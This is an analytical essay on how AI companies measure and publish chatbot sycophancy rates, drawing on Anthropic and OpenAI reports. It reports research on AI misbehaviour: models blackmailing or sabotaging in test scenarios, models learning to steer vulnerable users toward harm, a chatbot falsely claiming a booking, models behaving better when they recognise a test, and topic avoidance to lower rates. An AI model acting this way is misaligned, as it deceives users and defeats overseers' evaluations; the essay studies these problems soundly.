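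The company then draws a random sample of users, conversations or messages, and which of these it samples can change the result a lot. Suppose nine people each have one harmless conversation with a chatbot, and a tenth has 11 conversations, all containing dependence cues. The chatbot gave such cues to 10% of users but in 55% of conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled messages, so heavy users counted for more. A sample with one conversation per user gives everyone equal weight, so it may understate a problem that mostly affects heavy users.

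Anthropic classifies the conversations without having staff read them. It uses a tool now called Anthropic Insights, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024 under the name Clio. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups free-text answers by similarity, writes a short description of each group, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the counts and descriptions.

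Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. Such a question needs an explicit "nothing notable" option.

The same process can sort conversations by topic, so the man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets would count under health. A detailed breakdown is more informative but offers less privacy. If a group has 100 conversations and the company reports 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the company leaves that category out.

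### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

The most detailed rates of sycophancy in real conversations come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Removing repeat users left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out 37,657 conversations, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for general information.

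The researchers sorted these conversations into nine topics. Health and wellness accounted for 27%, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Relationships accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations, roughly 1,100 of about 3,400, so Anthropic focused on that topic.

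With about 4,500 conversations on relationships, the sampling error on the 25% is a little over one percentage point either way. The grader's mistakes are a larger source of uncertainty. Anthropic checked a small subset of verdicts by hand, using conversations that users shared through the feedback button, but the main text doesn't include the number checked or the rates of missed cases and false alarms.

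Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that pushback, combined with having only one person's account, makes it harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral.

More frequent pushback can explain only a little of the high rate for relationships. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, six more percentage points of it would raise the sycophancy rate by about half a point (0.06 × 9), while the gap between relationships and other topics is about 18 points. Part of the difference between the rates with and without pushback (18% and 9%) may also come from the definition, because giving in when challenged counts as sycophancy and can happen only in conversations with pushback.

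The figures don't quite fit together either. If users pushed back in about 16% of all guidance conversations, rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it would give an overall rate of about 10.4%, not 9%. Rounding explains only part of the gap. The pushback figure may be a simple average across topics that ignores their different sizes, so the true share could be lower. A table of raw counts would settle the question.

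### From the findings to a new model

Anthropic then used the results to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers identified the ways of pushing back that tended to produce sycophancy, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and invented relationship scenarios based on them. For each scenario, the model in training wrote two responses, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution.

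The researchers tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, choosing ones in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so sycophantic earlier replies make it harder for the new model to stop flattering the user.

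On this stress test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships, and less often across guidance topics as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

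The halved rate was measured on deliberately difficult conversations, so it does not mean that the deployment rate for relationships fell from 25% to 12.5%. To measure the new deployment rate, Anthropic would have to repeat the original count on conversations with Opus 4.7. Anthropic also cautions that many things change between model generations, and that without a comparison model it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed. It could have trained a second version of Opus 4.7 without the relationship scenarios, but this is expensive for a large model.

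### How the mix of users changes the rate

An overall rate depends on what people talk about as well as how the chatbot behaves. In Anthropic's study, 12% of guidance conversations were about relationships. Their sycophancy rate was 25%, so they contributed 3 percentage points to the overall rate of 9%. The other 88% contributed the remaining 6 points, so their average rate was 6 / 0.88, or about 6.8%.

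Suppose another company offers the same model in an app where 60% of guidance conversations are about relationships, and that the model behaves exactly as before on each topic.

| | Sycophancy rate | Share of chats on Claude | Share of chats on the other app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 25% | 12% | 60% |
| Everything else | 6.8% | 88% | 40% |
| Overall rate | | 9% | 17.7% |

The second company would publish a rate almost twice as high for an identical chatbot. A company could also lower its rate by attracting more people who want career advice. Statisticians solve the same problem when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations by applying each country's rates for each age group to one standard population. Chatbot companies could publish a rate for each topic and a total for an agreed mix of topics, alongside the total for their own users.

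The choice of denominator matters even more, because a company could truthfully publish very different rates from the same data. Sycophantic guidance appeared in 9% of the guidance conversations Anthropic studied, but in only about 0.5% of the 639,000 conversations it selected them from.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published several results from real conversations since the release of GPT-5, mostly as relative changes. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These preliminary figures came from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether a 75% fall was from 20% to 5% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

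Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These percentages measure signs of attachment in users, not how often ChatGPT encouraged it. For the chatbot's behaviour, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards for emotional reliance by about 80% compared with the August version, but it again didn't give the rate before or after.

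A very small percentage can still be a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026 would be 1.8 million. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged even 0.05% of users, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. The clinicians who judged responses for the company agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

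OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, contained less information about real use. It gave no rates for emotional reliance in early A/B tests, but described it as improved for the Thinking model and possibly worse for the Instant model than for its October predecessor. OpenAI explained that the results had wide error bars because unwanted responses were very rare and the tests were small.

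Williams and colleagues finally provided absolute rates in June 2026. They counted responses that encouraged harmful dependency or exclusivity, or manipulated the user within the relationship. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 12.6 such responses per 100,000 and GPT-5.4 Thinking gave 32.1, or about one in 3,100. Sycophancy was not among the 20 categories, so they gave no absolute counterpart to OpenAI's relative figures from August 2025.

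Williams and colleagues had also tried to predict the rates before looking at the results. They took real conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, had GPT-5.4 write the next response, and graded it. For dependency, this method predicted a rate of 10.6 per 100,000, a small improvement, but the actual rate more than doubled. The method did better on average, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the categories and models. Publishing a forecast and later the actual rate is good practice even when the forecast is wrong, because outsiders can then judge how far to trust the next one.

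OpenAI's more recent reports give test scores for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August 2026 update, reported that 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses in simulated conversations complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the previous default model. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in unwanted responses in experiments with real users, but gave no rate. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among teenagers. It cautioned that the tests used difficult cases and did not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in typical use.

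Meta's experiment with heart reactions also used live traffic, but it measured how often users reacted with hearts, not how often the chatbot flattered them.

### Are occasional reports enough?

Two former chief technologists at US federal agencies and a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission criticized OpenAI's October 2025 report in a piece Georgetown Law published a week later. They wrote that "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics do not suffice". They objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, committed to regular updates, or explained why it chose its categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. They also questioned how independent the company's clinicians were. They want safety data in real time, consistent criteria, and measurements over a long enough period to show whether harms are declining.

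OpenAI's later reports support much of this criticism. The company published a relative change in sycophancy, then a share of users, then a verdict of better or worse, then a rate per 100,000 responses. These measures are too different to show a trend. Scores on OpenAI's fixed tests also changed, even for the same model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 complied with its standards in 50% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, its report on GPT-5.1 gave the same August version a score of 68.8%, possibly because the test or the grader had changed. OpenAI had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

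Single snapshots can also be statistically misleading. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates often varied more during one model's time in use than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A company that picked a good week could therefore report an improvement that had little to do with its new model.

Real-time figures would not solve this problem for rare behaviours. At a rate of 12.6 per 100,000, a weekly sample of 50,000 responses would contain about six cases, so the measured rate would vary a lot from week to week by chance. A quarterly rate would be more useful, as long as the company kept the definition and grader fixed. Sycophancy in personal guidance is common enough to report monthly.

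Companies have two main arguments against greater openness. The first is privacy, which is a strong reason not to publish conversations but a weaker reason to withhold rates. Before releasing aggregate results from its own tool in August 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic, the specialists could not identify anyone, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group.

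The second argument is cost, but a deployment rate needs only a sample of conversations. The "significant compute cost" that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra is for monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI says its forecasting method requires a one-time investment in infrastructure, after which it can reuse its graders and draw on existing conversations. Free-text results take more work. Anthropic's staff reviewed every group description by hand before sharing it, though tallying the answers to one fixed question would avoid most of that work.

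Anthropic has also let outsiders choose what to measure. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each set their own questions for about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first public, independent research on an AI company's usage data. The company kept the right to review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but not to block unflattering findings. The pilot partly answers the objection that companies choose their own metrics, although Anthropic still chose the partners and paid for the analysis.

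### Design facts in the same reports

These reports also disclose some design choices. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, scoring the model's responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. In October, it said that clinicians had written ideal responses to mental health prompts, that its guides to desired and undesired behaviour had helped to train the model, and that ChatGPT now passed some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases.

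Anthropic was more specific about its relationship scenarios. It described the problem in real conversations, the data it built to correct that problem and the standard it used for grading. This comes close to what Georgetown Law requested, which is that companies publicise the specific changes they make to training data after a finding of sycophancy. But Anthropic did not publish the scenarios or say how many there were, and OpenAI did not publish how heavily it weighted its sycophancy score relative to other rewards. Both companies should also disclose whether they used the same grader to supply the reward and to measure the improvement, since a model can learn to score well with a particular grader without becoming less sycophantic.

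GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides which model answers each message. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports, outside its section on sycophancy, that OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included measured correctness, how often users preferred a response and when they switched models. So users' preferences were helping to decide which model they talked to, even while OpenAI was penalising sycophancy in the models themselves.

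## How a published rate can mislead

A company can count accurately, publish its definitions and margins of error, and still mislead readers. The rate may apply to a narrower situation than readers assume, or the company may have changed the chatbot in a way that improved the rate more than the behaviour.

### Training to the test

A developer can lower a test rate by training the model on cases like those in the test. Anthropic tried this on behaviour far more serious than flattery. In its test, a model working in a fictional organisation could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of cases.

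The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Anthropic could truthfully have published the 1% figure as a success, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

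A second set of training data consisted of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful answers. With one twenty-eighth as much data, the model trained on these conversations did as well on the original test and also improved on an audit. Comparing only their test rates would not have shown any difference between the two models. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on scenarios like those in the test. That model almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

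The same could happen with flattery. The invented company with 400 prompts about false health beliefs could train its chatbot on thousands of imaginary patients who have stopped their medicine. Its rate might fall from 9% to 1% while the chatbot kept praising hopeless business plans. If the training scenarios only resembled the test, as Anthropic's did, the company could also truthfully say that it had never trained on the test prompts.

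A published rate may be misleading if a model improves greatly on the published test but little or not at all on a test of the same behaviour in other situations. A company should therefore publish a second rate, from prompts on different subjects by writers who have not seen the training data, and state whether it trained on cases resembling either test. Such training is not misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's rules. However, it makes the test weaker evidence about anything broader.

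### Less praise, more acceptance of the user's premise

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of test messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. Ye and colleagues contrast OpenAI's claims with GPT-5's results on *ELEPHANT*, where the model remained substantially sycophantic. The detailed scores from Cheng and colleagues explain much of the discrepancy. Scores in the table are percentage points above the baseline, except in the last row, which gives the share of conflicts in which the model excused both sides.

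| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice: validation | 56 | 44 |
| Requests for advice: indirectness | 78 | 32 |
| Requests for advice: accepting the framing | 34 | 22 |
| Reddit writer at fault: validation | 76 | 45 |
| Reddit writer at fault: indirectness | 87 | 25 |
| Reddit writer at fault: accepting the framing | 34 | 41 |
| Unproven assumptions: accepting the framing | 34 | 45 |
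| Conflicts: excusing both sides | 40% | 22% |

GPT-5 was much more direct than GPT-4o and validated users less, so OpenAI's report of an improvement is plausible. But it accepted the user's framing more often on two of the three sets of prompts where the table gives that score, and when it was given both sides of a conflict. Its score on unproven assumptions was the highest of the eleven models. If a user writes that their partner doesn't care about them, for example, a chatbot might reply with a five-step plan for living with an uncaring partner. That reply accepts a claim the chatbot can't check, even though it doesn't flatter the user.

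The comparison is imperfect, because Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 and OpenAI used a later one. But a separate audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined more than 1,000 conversation turns and found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did and referred users to outside help more appropriately, but rarely pushed back. According to Klem and Peters, the intensity of overt praise in the audit's ChatGPT conversations averaged 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

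Training against one kind of sycophancy can leave another almost unchanged. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to validate users less. On requests for advice, its validation score fell from 59 points above the human baseline to 12 points below, while its framing score fell only from 30 to 27. Even training aimed at framing didn't reduce that score. OpenAI did not publish what the sycophancy score used in GPT-5's training measured, so outsiders can't tell whether it included framing.

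Publishing a separate rate for each kind of sycophancy, and using the same list of kinds for every release, would reveal such a shift. A single score would not, because a model's rate can differ from one kind to another, which is also why Gemini could rank first on one benchmark and last on another.

### Harm concentrated in a few users

An average can also hide the fact that a chatbot treats a small group of people much worse than everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could produce such a chatbot. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its responses thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated version, and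 repeated the process.

In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit theft. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then had only 2% of the users reward encouragement. Background notes included hints that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the rest appropriate advice.

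Standard tests missed the change: the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it made models look safer on the benchmarks. A company that trained a chatbot this way could have published better scores while the chatbot was still dangerous to some of its users.

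The experiment shows that targeting can arise, but it does not establish that any commercial chatbot does it. The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and they acknowledge that it does not represent real feedback in every setting. They reply that the result requires only a small minority of users to give exploitable feedback. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these too are small by the standards of 2026.

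There is less evidence from real users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The researchers chose these people because of the harm, so the figure cannot be a rate for typical users. It shows how bad conversations can become for individuals even if the average is low. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 described emotional dependency as highly important but apparently rare, and averages are least informative for problems of this kind.

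Simple arithmetic shows how the concealment works. Suppose two chatbots each have a deployment rate of 9% for sycophancy, and every user has the same number of conversations. The first chatbot is sycophantic in 9% of conversations with everyone. The second is sycophantic in 80% of conversations with a susceptible 2% of users and in 7.5% of conversations with the others:

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 7.5% = 1.6% + 7.35% ≈ 9%

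If a million people use the second chatbot, 20,000 of them get flattery in most of their conversations. On a test whose prompts contain no sign of a susceptible user, this chatbot would score 7.5% and look better than the first.

A larger random sample would help, but estimating the 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 conversations with susceptible users, and a company sampling at random would need about 12,500 conversations to find that many. It could instead sample more of the conversations that contain signs of loneliness, dependence or delusion, and publish the rate for those conversations separately. In a test, it could send pairs of prompts that differ only in how the user describes themselves.

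Both methods require the company to guess which signs matter. Williams and colleagues found that targeting also arose when the notes did not describe the exploitable users as gullible, so a guess could easily be wrong. The company can avoid guessing by publishing how the behaviour is distributed across users. Suppose it takes users with ten conversations each and counts those who encountered sycophancy in at least five. If conversations are independent apart from the differences between groups, the share would be about 0.1% for the first chatbot and 2% for the second, even though their average rates are identical.

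### Models that recognise a test

A test rate predicts everyday behaviour only if the chatbot behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. That assumption is less safe if the model recognises that it may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

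A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. A tester can measure the effect by running the same prompts with and without a sentence announcing a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added such a sentence to a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and cheating on a task is very different from flattering a user. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but offers little estimate of how much that changes its behaviour. A company that publishes a sycophancy rate should report both how often the model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

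In the best-known precedent, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that about 482,000 cars sold in the United States contained the software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had earlier found excess emissions by testing cars on the road with portable instruments. Volkswagen installed its software deliberately, while a chatbot may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, but measuring behaviour in ordinary use works as a check on both.

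For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a road test is a rate measured in deployment. Testers can also make their prompts more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated research tasks that older models could distinguish from real use at rates little better than chance. Newer models may notice clues that older ones missed, so testers need to check whether each model can tell the difference.

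### Overcorrection and avoidance

A chatbot that contradicts everyone never endorses a false belief, so it gets a perfect score on a test that contains only false beliefs. This is a practical danger for companies trying to lower a rate. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped affirming users even where affirmation was appropriate. The researchers then added "when it is appropriate to do so", but the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every prompt or to almost none. GPT-4o's framing score on requests for advice fell to 58 points below the human baseline. Since people accepted the framing in 60% of their replies, GPT-4o must have accepted it in only about 2%. Meanwhile, its validation score rose from 56 to 71.

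A perfect score can also mean that the model did not answer. After one kind of training, a small Llama model excused both sides in 0% of conflicts, but it failed to give the required verdict on most of the prompts.

Pairing each prompt with a similar one in which agreement is right guards against overcorrection. The chatbot should push back a little when the man says he stopped his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine. It should agree with a second man who asks whether to follow his doctor's advice to stop the same tablets after a run of low readings. A chatbot that argues with both men isn't exercising independent judgement. The invented company could write 200 pairs and publish two error rates, one for each kind of prompt.

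| | Endorses a false belief | Rejects a sound one | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful chatbot | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always disagrees | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Tests for flattery and comfort need paired cases as well. A tester could include a good poem alongside the bad one, and a user whose complaint about a friend is justified. People will disagree about some of these cases, so the tester should have several people judge them first and publish how often they agreed.

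A company could also improve its rate by avoiding difficult conversations. Hospitals faced a similar incentive in the early 1990s, when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the outcomes of heart bypass surgery. If a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk, the expected death rate is 2.8%. Turning away 15 of the sicker patients lowers it to about 1.5%, although the surgery is no better. Adjusting the figures for the severity of patients' illness reduces this incentive, but surgeons may notice signs of risk that the adjustment omits.

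*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) warned that report cards could give doctors and hospitals such an incentive. The earlier working-paper version, which used national data on Medicare patients, found that providers did select patients. It also found that report cards led to a better match between patients and hospitals. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, says that a larger share of sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases. Overall, though, treatment used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

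A company under pressure over its chatbot's relationship advice could have the chatbot decline the subject, or send everyone who raises it the same list of helplines. The chatbot's rate of sycophancy would fall, but people who might have benefited from a frank answer would not get one. To make this visible, the company should publish how often the chatbot refuses or redirects users on each topic, and measure whether the remaining answers helped.

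### When people use a different product from the one tested

A published rate can become outdated within a week of the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that results for the same named model differed between test dates and between the chat and API versions. A company can change a system prompt or replace a model without changing the name users see. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 report, once a user reached their usage limit, ChatGPT passed further messages to a smaller version of the model. A rate measured only on the main model would not cover those messages.

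The difference between the API and the consumer website is also hard to predict. Klem and Peters found more social sycophancy on ChatGPT's website than through the API, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* had found GPT-4o's praise more intense through the API, averaging 1.98 against 1.66 on the website. The studies measured different behaviours in different models, so no fixed correction can turn an API rate into a consumer one. The API's default randomness setting does not explain Klem and Peters's result either. They repeated the test on three of their four models with that setting at its minimum, and their statistical conclusions stayed the same in all 12 comparisons.

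They started every test in a fresh conversation, so their figures don't measure the effect of memory. Williams and colleagues suggest that users' feedback could inadvertently teach a personalised model harmful behaviour that appears only with their own profile. A tester could create accounts with realistic histories, send the same prompts with memory on and off, and publish both rates. Invented histories can't cover everything real users reveal, so the company should also compare deployment rates between users with memory on and users with it off. That comparison needs care, because the two groups may use the chatbot for different things.

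The company should repeat the test whenever the model, system prompt or memory feature changes. Running a small fixed test every week would also catch the effects of changes that the company did not expect to matter.

### What better testing can and cannot fix

Companies could reply that these are faults of careless testing, and that outside testers, repeated measurement and prompts kept secret from the developers would remove them. Much of this is right, because outside testers can measure the kinds of sycophancy that a company left out, add cases in which agreement is correct, and test the website instead of the API. Klem and Peters have released the program they used to send prompts to four consumer websites, along with 57,000 responses, so others can repeat their work. The websites may block automated visitors or change their layout, but a company that wanted independent checks could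 give testers reliable access.

Test prompts are hard to keep secret because an outsider who tests a commercial chatbot sends them to the company's own servers. Unless a contract forbids it, the company could read them and train on them before the next test. Testers can write new prompts each time, but they need to show that the new set is as difficult as the old one, for example by running both on an unchanged model. Even prompts the company has never seen offer limited protection if they closely resemble its training cases, as Anthropic's experiment showed. An auditor with access to the training data could look for such cases, but a tester with access only to the chatbot has to infer them from uneven results.

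Repeating a test does not remove errors that are the same every time. If a model recognises every weekly test and behaves differently during it, the company's results will be stable but misleading. A weekly average may also barely change if one user in fifty is in danger, and outsiders cannot calculate how results vary across users because only the company has the conversations.

Automated graders can repeat a mistake too. Williams and colleagues tried using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where a booking tool failed, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that it had booked a ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Language models recognised open encouragement of drug use or violence fairly well but could miss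 this subtler steering. A company using such a grader might record fewer failures after every round of training while missing this kind of steering, so people also need to read a random sample of the responses the grader passed.

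## How to disclose training objectives and reward signals

A published rate of how often a chatbot does something covers only the behaviour that someone chose to count. Information about the chatbot's design is relevant to everything it does, but is harder to interpret. Companies have published parts of every layer of design, and an outsider can learn much more from some layers than from others.

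### Written specifications

OpenAI gives each rule in its model specification a level of authority, which determines who can override it. In the October 2025 version, the rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, so users and developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can override it with an explicit instruction. The ban on pursuing revenue is a root-level rule, which nobody can override. According to its release notes, OpenAI also added a root-level section that month to discourage its models from isolating users or encouraging emotional reliance, even when a user sees the chatbot as a companion. A companion app can therefore probably ask the model to flatter users, but not to act jealous of their friends.

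The specification also includes sample exchanges. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and OpenAI considers it a violation to praise the poem without mentioning the syllables. Testers can turn such examples into prompts. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. GPT-5 had scored worst of eleven models on prompts of that kind in *ELEPHANT*. Readers can learn from the revision what OpenAI now wants, but not whether the company has changed its training.

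OpenAI acknowledges that the public text of its specification may not include every detail, and that the specification describes the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory.

Anthropic's constitution is closer to a training objective. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* called it a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, while warning that Claude might not always live up to it. The constitution asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. When Anthropic trained Claude on invented relationship problems, it graded the responses against this text, so readers know the standard behind at least some of the rewards, but not how the grader scored a kind but evasive reply against a frank but cold one. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also states that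 some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document.

A company can also train a model on a specification that it hasn't published. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how, in late 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. The document was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used it in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026.

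### Reward signals and their weights

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is still an unusually complete public example of disclosure, because Han and colleagues named each signal and gave its weight. But a weight is of little use unless the reader also knows how much that signal's scores vary.

Suppose a company adds a prediction of users' thumbs-up ratings to its main reward signal, making the total reward the main score plus w times the predicted rating. Depending on w, a man who tells the chatbot he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets might get a frank reply or a flattering one.

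| | Main score | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Flattering reply | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Training favours the flattering reply if

0.74 + 0.90w > 0.80 + 0.30w

which simplifies to w > 0.06 / 0.60, or w > 0.1. A weight that looks small next to the main signal's weight of 1 is therefore enough to reverse the outcome. If the main signal had separated the two replies by 0.30 instead of 0.06, w would have had to exceed 0.5. A company that publishes weights should also publish how much each score typically differs between responses to the same prompt. Better still, it could train the model with and without the signal and publish how the behaviour changed, as Meta's researchers did for hearts.

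Readers also need to know who gave the ratings. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. The man with high blood pressure hopes to hear that he can do without his tablets, so he is a poor judge of a reply that says he can. Thumbs ratings in an app always come from the person who asked. Using other raters reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since professional raters can also reward sycophancy.

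### Training data

Companies rarely publish the data behind a large commercial chatbot, and user conversations are too private to release. The training data for OLMo 3, a small model, is public, so anyone can search it for examples in which the assistant gives in to a user. Even so, Yang and colleagues had to run benchmarks to find out how sycophantic the finished model was.

A company that keeps its data private could still publish statistics about it. For example, it could have a grader label which responses in a sample of user-rated responses are sycophantic, then report how often users gave a thumbs-up to those and to the others. If users approved of the sycophantic ones much more often, readers would know before any training that the ratings reward flattery. These statistics would be more useful than a general description of where the data came from.

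### System prompts

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) compared what the main developers published about their system prompts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. Meta and DeepSeek had released their models for others to run with any prompt, but did not disclose the prompts used in their own services. Anthropic published its prompts but left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and xAI had recently started publishing the prompts for its chatbot, Grok.

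A dated series of prompts is more useful than a single copy. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison reorganised it so that readers can see which lines changed between versions, such as from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. If a company adds a line telling the chatbot not to open with praise, readers can infer that the model had been doing so. The absence of such a line is harder to interpret. Lambert quotes Askell explaining that prompt writers start with tests and look for a prompt that passes them. So if a prompt doesn't mention flattery, the model may not need the instruction, or the company may never have tested for it.

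xAI began publishing after an embarrassing incident. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone made an unauthorised change on 14 May to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and bypassed the company's review process. xAI responded by putting its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

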